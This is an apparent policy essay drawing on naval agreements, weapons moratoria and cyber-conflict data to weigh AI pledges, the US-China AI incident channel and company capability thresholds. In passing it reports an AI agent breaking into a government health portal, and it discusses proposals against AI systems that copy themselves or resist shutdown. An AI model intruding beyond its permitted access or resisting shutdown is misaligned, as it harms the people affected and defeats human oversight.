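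### The dialogue and the channel of 2026

The governments took up part of this agenda within weeks. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counted the New York talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Officials from the two countries had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024.

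Days later, at the White House, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, put the next round in November. The American fact sheet called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and scheduled the next exchange "by November 2026". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Xinhua's announcement kept the old term.

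Accounts differ on whether the channel is running. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, said in a Chinese state television report (陈, 2026, *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*) that he understood it had begun operating. More than a month later, Bessent still spoke only of an agreement to establish it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

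Bessent had said in a speech on the 10th that the November exchange would take place around the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

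The one AI result that Bessent announced afterwards was a declaration that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes no news from him about the testing methods or the incident channel, and it doesn't make clear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue. The November exchange therefore took place at least between the two presidents, but its only known result is a principle reported by one side, with no procedure attached. The two presidents will have another chance in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

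Two weeks before the summit, Erica Lonergan, who earlier compared AI to electricity, warned against expecting too much from the dialogue and channel. Her paper *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) argues that they are confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that lower the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its forces. In her view, they fall outside arms control because they would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and nobody could verify or enforce them.

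She is right about the category, but the 1972 agreement belongs to it too, so the category does not determine how much the new arrangements can achieve. The 1972 agreement gave each navy a list of specific things not to do, and the reviews worked because officers could compare an encounter with the list. So far the 2026 arrangements consist of a meeting and a telephone line, with no such list. In that respect they resemble the US-China agreement of 1998.

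Perry World House thinks a common excuse for leaving out the rules, that AI changes too fast, is exaggerated. It argues that the pace that matters for a military agreement is how quickly armed forces can absorb AI, which is slow enough that rules written now would stay relevant for years. It adds that commercial development helps in one way, because companies' testing standards are partly public and an agreement can refer to them more easily than to secret programmes. The argument about slow adoption is more persuasive for planning staffs and weapons than for hacking, since an intelligence agency can adopt a new model without retraining an army.

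### A position, a signal and an incident

The 1972 rules depended on three facts about ships: their positions are visible, they can signal, and a dangerous encounter leaves evidence that officers can examine afterwards. Drones mostly share these features, but software does not, so similar rules for software would require deliberately building substitutes.

| | Ships in 1972 | Drones | Software agents |
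|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Visible by eye and on radar | Visible, with nobody aboard to question | The network an agent is working in, which its operator tries to hide |
| Signal | Flags, lights and radio | Radio, plus a mark showing that the vehicle has no crew | A message between governments claiming or disowning the agent |
| Incident to review | A dated encounter that both crews saw | The same, plus software records that only the owner holds | An effect on the victim's systems, plus records on both sides |

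Position is the hardest to replace. A spying agent in a ministry's network is like a submarine, because announcing its location would defeat its purpose. The navies left submarines out of their agreement for that reason, and governments would probably never sign an AI agreement that tried to cover all intrusions. A narrower rule might work, in which governments name a few networks where no agent should be, starting with those used for nuclear command. A victim that found an agent in one of these networks would have grounds for a complaint, even without knowing where every other intruder was.

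A signal is easier to devise but easier to abuse. A government could use the incident channel to say that an agent was malfunctioning and being shut down, but a government that had ordered the attack could say the same. In the repeated game, with a 30 percent chance that a violation raises the alarm and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, restraint needed each side to value the next round at least 0.91 times as much as the present one. If explanations over the channel clear up half of the false alarms and none of the real ones, the figure drops to 0.83 and restraint becomes easier. If guilty governments also explain away half of the real alarms, it rises to 0.95, which makes restraint harder than it would be with no channel.

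More generally, the channel helps as long as the drop in the chance of catching a violation is less than twice the drop in the chance of a false alarm. Evidence keeps the channel within that limit. A government that blames a malfunction could hand over the agent's records, or at least stop the agent within an hour of the call, and it would be reluctant to do either if it wanted the attack to succeed. The explanation would also lose credibility at a yearly review if repeated malfunctions had all damaged the same rival.

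There is already a plausible candidate for an incident that two navies could review. CNN reported in September that a chatbot had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, leading American military analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear material. The military had begun preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the report and found that AI had helped to write it. The case has a date, a ship and a chain of documents, so officers from both navies could discuss it as their predecessors discussed near collisions. If the military had boarded a Chinese vessel because of such an error, Beijing would have wanted that discussion.

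Many AI incidents would reach the review late or never. When two ships collide, both crews know at once. But when one of OpenAI's agents broke into a government health portal in June, OpenAI didn't notice until August and didn't tell Australia until September.

Under the 1972 agreement, the injured navy made the complaint. Bessent's version of the AI channel relies on each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, so the responsible side must speak first, often about a failure the other has not discovered. Governments will sometimes admit such failures when they expect discovery soon and fear what the victim will assume, but otherwise they have little reason to. A channel on which the victim could also ask whether the other side's model was responsible, with a deadline for the answer, would depend less on honesty. After the balloon episode, Beijing may find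 the deadline harder to accept than the question.

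## Case studies of lines drawn by declaration: moratoria and AI pledges

The American and Soviet navies took four years to go from a first proposal to signed rules. A government can also draw a line alone, in a day, by declaring a moratorium, a public promise to stop doing something without a treaty. A promise this easy to make matters only if it changes how someone behaves.

### The anti-satellite pledge

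On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US commitment "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2022). The United States was the first state to make this promise and wanted it to become an international norm.

The promise was worded narrowly. A direct-ascent missile flies to its target from the ground, a ship or an aircraft without entering orbit, and a test is destructive only if it breaks something up. The United States could still build such missiles, fire them at empty points in space, jam satellites or attack them from orbit. Because the promise covered only tests, it also left wartime use open.

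Harris gave debris as the reason, saying that a fragment the size of a basketball would destroy a satellite and one as small as a grain of sand could do serious damage. Five months earlier Russia had hit one of its own satellites in a test. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*, it left about 1,500 trackable pieces and endangered the seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian. The Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

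Debris also makes a destructive test easy to detect. Several countries track objects in orbit, so a state can't hide a test or convincingly blame it on someone else. A ban on anti-satellite weapons would have been less clear, because interceptors built to stop missiles can also hit satellites. In 2008 the US Navy used one to shoot down a failing American spy satellite. Such a ban would have covered those interceptors too, or started an argument about which ones counted.

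The 2008 case also shows a gap in the pledge. The American government said it fired to protect people from the satellite's toxic fuel, and did not call the shot a test, so a future president could argue that the pledge didn't apply to a similar shot.

By December 2022 nine states had joined the United States in its moratorium on kinetic anti-satellite tests: Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France, according to Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022). By the end of 2023 the total, including the United States, had reached 37, mainly because the whole European Union joined.

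The UN General Assembly resolution *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) asked every state to join the United States in promising not to conduct such tests. It passed on 7 December by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Of the four states that had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, only the United States voted in favour. Russia and China voted against, and India, which had destroyed one of its own satellites in 2019, abstained. Iran also voted against. Russia and China objected that Washington was giving up tests it no longer needed while keeping the weapons.

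The United States has kept its word so far and has not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008. But Congress has never written the restraint into law, as the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* points out, so a president could end it with another announcement. Meanwhile the competition has moved to weapons in orbit, which the pledge does not cover because they are not direct-ascent missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) reported the American disclosure of orbital weapons in October, and Lawrence (2026), in *China’s recent space test adds to orbital weapon drumbeat*, described a Chinese test about a month after that disclosure.

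It is too early to conclude that the pledge has stopped other states from destroying satellites with missiles. No state did so between the pledge and the end of 2025, but such events were already rare, with four between January 2007 and April 2022. If they occur at random at that rate, the chance of a gap this long would be about 38 percent even without the pledge. The gap would have to last until about 2033 for that chance to fall below 5 percent.

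### Biological weapons and nuclear tests

Older moratoria have longer track records. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, even for retaliation, and limited the military to defensive research such as vaccines. A few months later he also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things produce. By 1973 the United States had destroyed its stockpile. Giving up these weapons was easy because germs act slowly and can drift back over the army that releases them, and because the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The United States also had an interest in discouraging poorer states from acquiring a cheap means of mass killing.

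Other governments joined through the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans making and keeping such weapons. "No biological weapons" is as simple a rule as "no gas", but outsiders could not see whether a laboratory was obeying it, and the treaty provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped run it, later said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

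Suspicions that the army had defied Nixon's order were wrong, but in 1975 a Senate committee learned that CIA officers had defied it by keeping about 11 grams of shellfish toxin.

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 was easier to monitor but much harder to keep. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing by early November, while their diplomats negotiated a treaty in Geneva. Most earlier tests had taken place in the atmosphere, where fallout made them detectable. But all three countries were still improving their warheads quickly, and none treated the pause as permanent. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had made no such pledge, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

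In August 1961, about two weeks after the Berlin Wall went up, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It set off more than fifty devices by early November, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, and the United States resumed testing underground in September. The Soviet leadership broke the moratorium openly because it had decided that the tests, and the display of strength, were worth the condemnation.

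The American moratorium on nuclear testing began as a law in 1992, when Congress voted for a nine-month halt and President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed it as part of a larger spending bill. President Bill Clinton extended the halt and signed a comprehensive test ban treaty in 1996. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the United States still observes the moratorium.

By then the promise had become much easier to keep. The United States had already conducted more than a thousand tests, its main rival had collapsed, and its laboratories were learning to check old warheads with computer simulations. Russia had stopped testing in 1990. France broke its own moratorium with six explosions in 1995 and 1996 and then gave up testing for good. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested later, but none of them had promised not to.

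The remaining dispute is over the smallest blasts, which sensors can miss. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials have met quietly this year to discuss American allegations that China has resumed testing.

| Moratorium | Act given up | Could others see a breach? | Loss to the declarer | Who joined | Outcome |
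|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Having them at all | Hardly ever | Small | Most states, by treaty | The United States largely complied; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Every test explosion | Yes, except small underground tests | Large | The Soviet Union and Britain, but not France | Collapsed in 1961 |
| Nuclear tests, 1992 | Every test explosion | Yes, except the smallest | Moderate, then falling | All five older nuclear powers by 1996 | Still in force |
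| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Breaking up a target with a direct-ascent missile | Yes | Small | 36 states, none of which had done it | Kept so far |

In these cases, declarers kept their own promises because doing so required little sacrifice. Visibility let others tell whether a state that had joined was cheating. Violations of the 1958 moratorium were easy to see, but keeping it required more sacrifice, and it failed openly. The Soviet Union secretly broke the biological ban, which required little sacrifice but was hard to monitor. Four cases can't settle how much each condition contributes, especially since the end of the Cold War helped the 1992 moratorium in several ways at once.

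### Who decides on a nuclear launch

AI declarations meet fewer of these conditions.

| Declaration | Does it name an act? | Could outsiders see a breach? | Loss to the declarers | Who has joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch, 2022–2024 | Yes, with vague edges | No | Small | The United States, Britain, France and China |
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, September 2026 | No | No | Small | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission |
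| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | Some of its examples do | In a few cases | None for campaigners | Scientists, politicians and campaign groups |
| Companies' capability thresholds, since 2023 | No, they describe a level of ability | Only with outside testing | Possibly very large | Many leading companies, on different terms |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | Not yet | Perhaps, for late incident reports | Small so far | Open for negotiation |

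On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Of the AI pledges, this commitment is the most like the successful moratoria, because it covers a single decision and requires governments to give up little. But each government has to take the others' word, as with the ban on biological weapons.

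Two years later Donald Trump and Xi made the promise broader but less clear. AsiaOne reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave three versions of it in one television interview: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human. A drone that picked its own target in a skirmish would break the first version but arguably not the other two.

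Russia is the only one of the five older nuclear powers that has not made a comparable promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. It had an opportunity on 19 November 2026, when Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for the first meeting of its kind. The three presidents repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Apart from nuclear matters, the Arms Control Association lists UN reform, oil production and criticism of the International Criminal Court as the main points of their statement, and does not list human control of launches.

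### Statements about control

In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission backed a broader declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider an institution that could verify standards and convene states when AI crossed agreed levels of ability.

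None of this names an act that a state would stop doing. "Control" comes in degrees, and a government can claim to have it until it plainly does not. The signatories also leave out the states with the most to give up, whereas the opponents of the anti-satellite resolution included such states. Neither the United States nor China signed, and no signatory has nuclear weapons of its own. The next day Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Xi did call for human control of AI at the White House that week, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported.

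The September signatories could still succeed without the leading powers, since states without nuclear weapons helped make those weapons illegitimate. But those states could point to a nuclear explosion. The September signatories will have to specify what conduct they object to before they can shame anyone for it.

Campaigners have been more specific. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. Its examples of what to ban included letting AI launch nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without permission. With less than four weeks left before the deadline, governments have not agreed on any such limits.

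A year after the launch, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) concentrated on limiting recursive self-improvement, the process called "intelligence recursion" in the debate over sabotaging AI projects. This narrower demand follows the example of the anti-satellite pledge, but recursive self-improvement is much harder to recognise than the debris from an anti-satellite test.

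*Say No To Reckless AI*, from the rival campaign Stop the Race to Replace Humans, opposes AI systems designed so that they can copy themselves, improve themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. This rule covers what a system can do, so it resembles a ban on a class of weapon. A developer could break it without intending to, and a system able to copy itself might violate it without ever doing so. A ban on AI systems actually copying themselves to other people's computers would cover less, but the owners of those computers might find evidence of a violation.

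### Companies' capability thresholds

AI companies use the word "threshold" to mean a level of model ability that obliges them to add safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first policy based on such thresholds in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds and not to develop or release any model if they could not keep its risks below them.

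Even the company that owns a model can find it hard to tell whether the model has crossed a threshold. Testers can show that a model has an ability, but if they fail to, they may only have prompted it poorly. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for helping with weapons. Treating a model as over the threshold when in doubt is sensible, but outsiders cannot check how a company applies this rule without access to the tests.

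These promises are also hard to keep when they apply, since a company that stops may lose the market to one that does not. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training if its protections fell behind. The company dropped that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, reasoning that pausing alone would leave the field to less careful developers. The powers that stopped nuclear testing in 1958 were in a similar position when France went ahead with its own tests.

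The best remedy so far is to make the thresholds visible to others. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) records a commitment made on 9 November by six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, create a public repository and accept independent evaluation. If they do, a company could at least compare its rivals' results with its own. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers were not among the first signatories, so the companies most likely to worry one another remain outside the agreement.

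### The Manchester Compact

Three weeks after the Paris declaration, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and accept that humans must always retain control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the plan. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a Manchester Compact with four guardrails:

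- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the wrong hands.

The first and last describe a good outcome, and no one could point to the day a state violated them. The second is easier to turn into a rule. The British government's own cybersecurity bill requires operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and a similar deadline for AI incidents would give officials a date and a document to cite in a dispute. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. Those should show whether the compact will contain anything as specific as a reporting deadline.

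Its main advantage is the G20's membership, which includes the United States, China, Russia and India. All four have nuclear weapons, and none signed the September call. Trump is hostile to international schemes, so a binding text is unlikely, though his understanding with Xi suggests he might accept a principle.

Britain also wants international agreement before it introduces an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Nixon and Harris instead gave something up first and then invited others to follow. A British rule binding British laboratories would affect fewer leading developers than an American one, but the compact could be modelled on it.

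### Promises that cost nothing

There is good evidence for the sceptical view that the successful pledges only forbade what the declarer had no wish to do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) argues for a ban on the grounds that states would lose little by accepting one. Germ weapons had doubtful value to a nuclear power, and by 1992 the United States had less to learn from nuclear testing. When a pledge required a real sacrifice, in 1958 and in Anthropic's case, the declarer eventually withdrew it or a partner broke it.

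A little arithmetic shows what the sceptic leaves out. Suppose that a government would gain b from a forbidden act, would lose k in reputation and goodwill if others caught it breaking its word, and would be caught with probability p. The promise changes what it does only when

0 < b < pk

If the government's gain from breaking the promise, b, is below zero, it would have refrained anyway. If b is above pk, the chance of discovery times the loss from being caught, it breaks the promise. With k = 5, a promise about something everyone can see (p = 1) holds against any gain up to 5. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the promise holds only against gains up to 0.5.

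The sceptic describes b on the day of the announcement, but b can rise later. The test moratorium was easy to keep in the calm of the 1990s and came under pressure in late 2025, when Washington and Moscow threatened to resume testing. By then, testing meant abandoning a position held for more than thirty years. Nixon's promise went further because he also destroyed the stockpile and closed the programme. A successor who changed his mind would have had to rebuild both, which lowers b regardless of any effect on reputation.

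Such pledges are also aimed at states that want to commit the act. Russia had destroyed a satellite only five months before Harris spoke. The United States' pledge couldn't bind Russia, but it meant that Russia could no longer answer that everybody does it, and Russia had to vote against 155 other states. It is unknown whether that has stopped a test.

For AI, the formula favours early promises about visible acts. The gain from handing over a hacking campaign or a whole stage of research to AI is likely to grow as models improve, so a promise that is easy this year may be too difficult in three years. But early rules may describe the wrong method, as the 1899 declaration on gas did. Drafters can reduce that risk by describing the harm and leaving the method open. The anti-satellite pledge did this only in part. Banning the deliberate creation of lasting debris would have covered weapons in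 orbit as well as missiles from the ground.

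## Incident records: cyber operations and gray-zone competition

Governments that make pledges also compete every day in ways the pledges do not cover. They spy on each other, test each other's borders and break into each other's networks, usually without firing a shot. If rivals in constant contact settle on unwritten limits, signs of those limits should appear in the record of this competition.

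### Small grabs and gradual campaigns

*Mastering the Gray Zone* (Mazarr, 2015) describes gray-zone campaigns as gradual efforts that combine many moves towards one political aim, mostly using non-military tools. Mazarr thought this method suited "measured revisionists", states that want more influence but fear a major war.

His claim that this is a new form of conflict is doubtful. A critic in War on the Rocks replied that the Chinese Communists won power through such a campaign and later used irregular tactics to seize territory at sea. If the critic is right, gray-zone rivalry has a longer history to learn from, including well-recorded land disputes.

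*Taking Territory*, a new book by the political scientist Dan Altman, draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 (Zeringue 2026). Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then occupied a large territory. Since then, attackers have more often seized a small region and tried to avoid a war over it. Many scholars credit the decline of conquest to a norm against changing borders by force. Altman replies that large conquests became rarer while small ones continued (Dickey Center, *Dan Altman*, 2026).

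In slides published by the research company NSI (2018), Altman explains that these faits accomplis appeal to attackers because they require no credible threat beforehand, though credibility helps an attacker keep what it took.

Altman's doctoral research traced similar moves in the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949, when each side looked for a move that left the other to fire first. Soviet forces closed the roads and railways to the western half of the city but did not attack Western troops. American and British aircraft then flew in supplies, and the Soviets would have had to shoot them down to stop them.

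The attacker has to guess where the defender's limit lies, and Altman finds that wrong guesses started many of the wars since 1945. Argentina, for example, seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 without expecting Britain to send a fleet. His cases are mostly small islands, rugged or thinly populated land, and covert infiltration, according to another article in War on the Rocks. Owners often give up such places because they are worth little. A hacker can reach something far more valuable, such as a ministry's files, and the owner may not notice for years.

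### An agreement nobody negotiated

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett think that hacking has produced limits of its own. They make the full argument in their 2022 book *Cyber Persistence Theory*, but its main steps are already in Fischerkeller and Harknett's 2018 paper, *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*.

Because networks are connected, every state is always within reach of every other, a condition called constant contact. Software also changes all the time, so a way in that works today may be gone next month. A state that pauses loses ground, so all of them keep operating. They can gain a great deal this way because many small thefts add up. Examples include China's theft of data on the F-35 fighter and North Korean bank robberies that are believed to have helped pay for the country's nuclear weapons.

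None of this requires a war, and rivals have reasons to avoid one. A destructive cyberwar would be long and expensive and would probably bring few lasting gains. An operation as harmful as an armed attack would also give the victim a legal right to reply with ordinary weapons. Fischerkeller and Harknett conclude that rivals have settled into an "agreed competition" in which they keep harm below the level of an armed attack. They adapt the idea from Kahn, who wrote of an "agreed battle" in which both sides accept limits without discussing or even fully understanding them.

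If they are right, continuous contact can produce a threshold without an explosion or a treaty. But the theory is hard to test, because they infer the ceiling from states having stayed under it, then use the ceiling to explain why states stay under it. Legro avoided this circular reasoning by rating his norms on evidence from before the war. The agreed ceiling also protects very little, because a state can lose its weapons designs and its officials' personal files without anyone crossing it.

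The theory also supports a policy. In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted "persistent engagement", the practice of operating constantly inside foreign networks to disrupt attacks near their source. Fischerkeller and Harknett expected this to be stable. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), replied that pushing back might calm rivals or provoke them to do more. They saw a steady rise in aggression over thirty years. The Pentagon's central cyber force grew from about 25 people in 1998 to more than 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 by 2018, and operations that once looked risky became routine. A limit that rises a little every year would be hard to distinguish from salami tactics.

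### Counting the operations

Political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and Benjamin Jensen maintain the best-known record, the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset. It covers only dyads, or pairs of states, with a long-standing rivalry. The researchers search public sources for operations by one government against the other and leave out ordinary crime. One entry may cover thousands of break-ins in the same campaign.

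The coders sort operations into three types. Espionage steals information. Disruption is harassment that takes little effort, such as flooding a website with traffic until it fails. Degradation damages or destroys part of the target's networks or the things those networks control. The coders also score severity on a scale up to 10, meaning mass death. To measure escalation, they look for the most severe cyber operation the victim launched in reply over the following year.

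Valeriano and Jensen (2019), in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, reported 272 operations between 2000 and 2016.

| Type | Operations | No cyber reply within a year | Reply of severity 1–3 | Reply of severity 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 148 | 107 | 19 | 22 |
| Disruption | 89 | 59 | 23 | 7 |
| Degradation | 35 | 18 | 11 | 6 |
| **Total** | **272** | **184** | **53** | **35** |

Two-thirds of the operations drew no cyber reply, and no reply scored above 6 for severity. Most replies were about as severe as the original operation or milder. Valeriano and Jensen compare this pattern to the lowest group of rungs on Kahn's escalation ladder. They found that only 11 operations, or 4 percent, won even a temporary concession, and all 11 were combined with other pressure such as sanctions or diplomacy.

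Responses varied more than the totals suggest. Victims replied to 49 percent of degradation operations but only 28 percent of espionage operations, so they seem to treat damage as more serious than theft. Of the 35 replies that scored 4 or more for severity, 25 were American counterattacks on Russian and Chinese hackers, so they are better evidence of American practice than of a rule that all rivals share.

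According to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, version 2.0, released in 2022, covers 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, of which 61 percent are espionage, 28 percent disruption and just under 11 percent degradation. Concessions fell to 2.8 percent. Incidents with a severity of 4 more than doubled to 115, few reached 5 or 6, and none went higher. A broader European collection, EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, lists 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. The two totals are not comparable because the American researchers count only operations between rival governments.

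### What the counts leave out

The reply column includes only replies made by hacking. In 2022 Iran attacked Albanian government systems because Albania had hosted an Iranian opposition group. Albania considered asking its NATO allies for collective defence, then broke off relations and expelled Iran's diplomats. Kahn put a break in relations at rung 10 of his escalation ladder, but the table would count Albania's response as no reply. The table may also count unrelated operations as replies, because rivals who hack each other constantly will often do so within a year of any given operation.

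Secrecy biases the counts in both directions. An undiscovered intrusion cannot provoke a response, so the share of all operations that draw one is probably lower than a third. But governments also hide their retaliation, and victims sometimes hide the attack.

None of these operations started a war, but wars are rare, and 21 years is too short a time to show that the risk is low. If the chance of a cyber operation starting a war were the same every year, 21 years without such a war would rule out only a chance above about 13 percent a year. A risk of 5 percent a year would be alarming and would still fit the record.

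### Poor tools for escalation

Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan explain this by the limits of cyber tools. In a 2019 article, which she published as Erica Borghard, they called cyber operations "imperfect tools of escalation", and they developed the argument in a 2023 book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*. Healey and Jervis summarise their reasons. Hackers build a capability for a particular network, so it may not be ready when a crisis breaks out. Its effects are uncertain and often small. Using it shows the victim which flaw to repair. And a victim that wants to retaliate with force has few military options that suit the offence.

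Erica Lonergan argues in *The Cyber Escalation Fallacy* (2022) that hacking seldom kills and is easy to deny, which gives leaders room to settle a dispute. North Korea made at least four major cyberattacks on South Korea, and the South did little more than name the culprit. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes that might have killed about 150 people, and the United States hacked Iranian computer systems instead. She describes a firebreak between cyberattacks and conventional force, much like the one around nuclear weapons.

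The Iranian case supports one of her points, since Trump chose hacking because it was less deadly and Iran did not respond with violence. But it may weaken another, because if hacking appeals to leaders for how little it does, the gap between hacking and bombing may last only as long as hacking stays mild.

### The crisis nobody has had

Fischerkeller (2021), who helped develop cyber persistence theory, thinks people have drawn too much comfort from the data. In *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?*, he accepts that hacking has not led to war in ordinary times, but disputes the claim that it would help calm a crisis, when both sides think war is likely and time is short. He argues that none of the disputes in the dataset meets the usual definitions of a crisis. In a standard record of military disputes, only 23 percent counted as crises under one strict definition, so we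 can learn little about the most dangerous moments from evidence about disputes. No two nuclear-armed equals have ever used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 came closer to a test. Hackers supporting each side attacked the other's websites while the two air forces fought. The hacking seems to have done little damage. But neither country has cyber forces like those of the United States or China, so the episode does not answer Fischerkeller's argument.

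*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), by Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, describes how a crisis might go wrong. A powerful cyberattack needs months of reconnaissance inside the target network, which militaries call operational preparation of the environment. To the victim, this looks almost the same as spying. The intruders behind Ukraine's first blackout, in 2015, may even have begun as spies and changed their aim later. If American and Chinese aircraft collided and both governments started searching their networks more thoroughly, they would find intruders who had been there for years, just when they were most inclined to expect an attack. In the repeated game, a crisis makes false alarms more likely and gives each side less time to check them.

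Buchanan and Cunningham found that American policymakers recognised the danger that confusing preparation for a cyberattack with the attack itself might start a war. Chinese military writers noted that the two are hard to tell apart, but did not discuss this danger. Healey and Jervis add that cyberattacks work best by surprise, so a government that thinks war is coming anyway has a reason to use them early. In their view, hacking reduces tension in quiet times and increases it in a crisis.

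### Three readings of the calm

Researchers agree that rivals have held back in cyber operations but disagree about why. The reason may be a norm, the rivals' fear of each other, or the weakness of cyber weapons.

| Reading | What holds states back | Evidence that would favour it | The record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | A belief that crippling cyberattacks are wrong | A state turns down a useful attack on a country that could not hit back | Russia twice cut power in Ukraine |
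| Mutual caution | Fear of what the rival would do in return | States attack weak rivals harder than strong ones | Russia has never cut power in the United States |
| Weak weapons | Too little to gain | States at war use everything they have and still achieve little | Cyberattacks have played a minor part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine |

Of the explanations for restraint in cyber operations, a norm has the least support. Healey wrote in 2013 that states had created a "de facto norm" by staying below full-scale cyberwar, but that describes their conduct, not their beliefs. Valeriano and Jensen also write of a "normative system of restraint", but attribute it largely to the ineffectiveness of harsher attacks. Such restraint is closer to Sagan's prudent habit than to a taboo, and it would lapse once harsher attacks began to work.

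Mutual caution could explain why Russian hackers caused blackouts in Ukraine but not in the United States. American officials said in 2018 that Russian hackers had reached the control rooms of US electric utilities and could have caused blackouts, but no blackouts followed. Another War on the Rocks article describes how such caution might develop as states fear retaliation for a deadly operation and learn each other's limits through practice. But a difference in motive could also explain the pattern, since Russia was already fighting Ukraine and had no similar reason to black out American cities.

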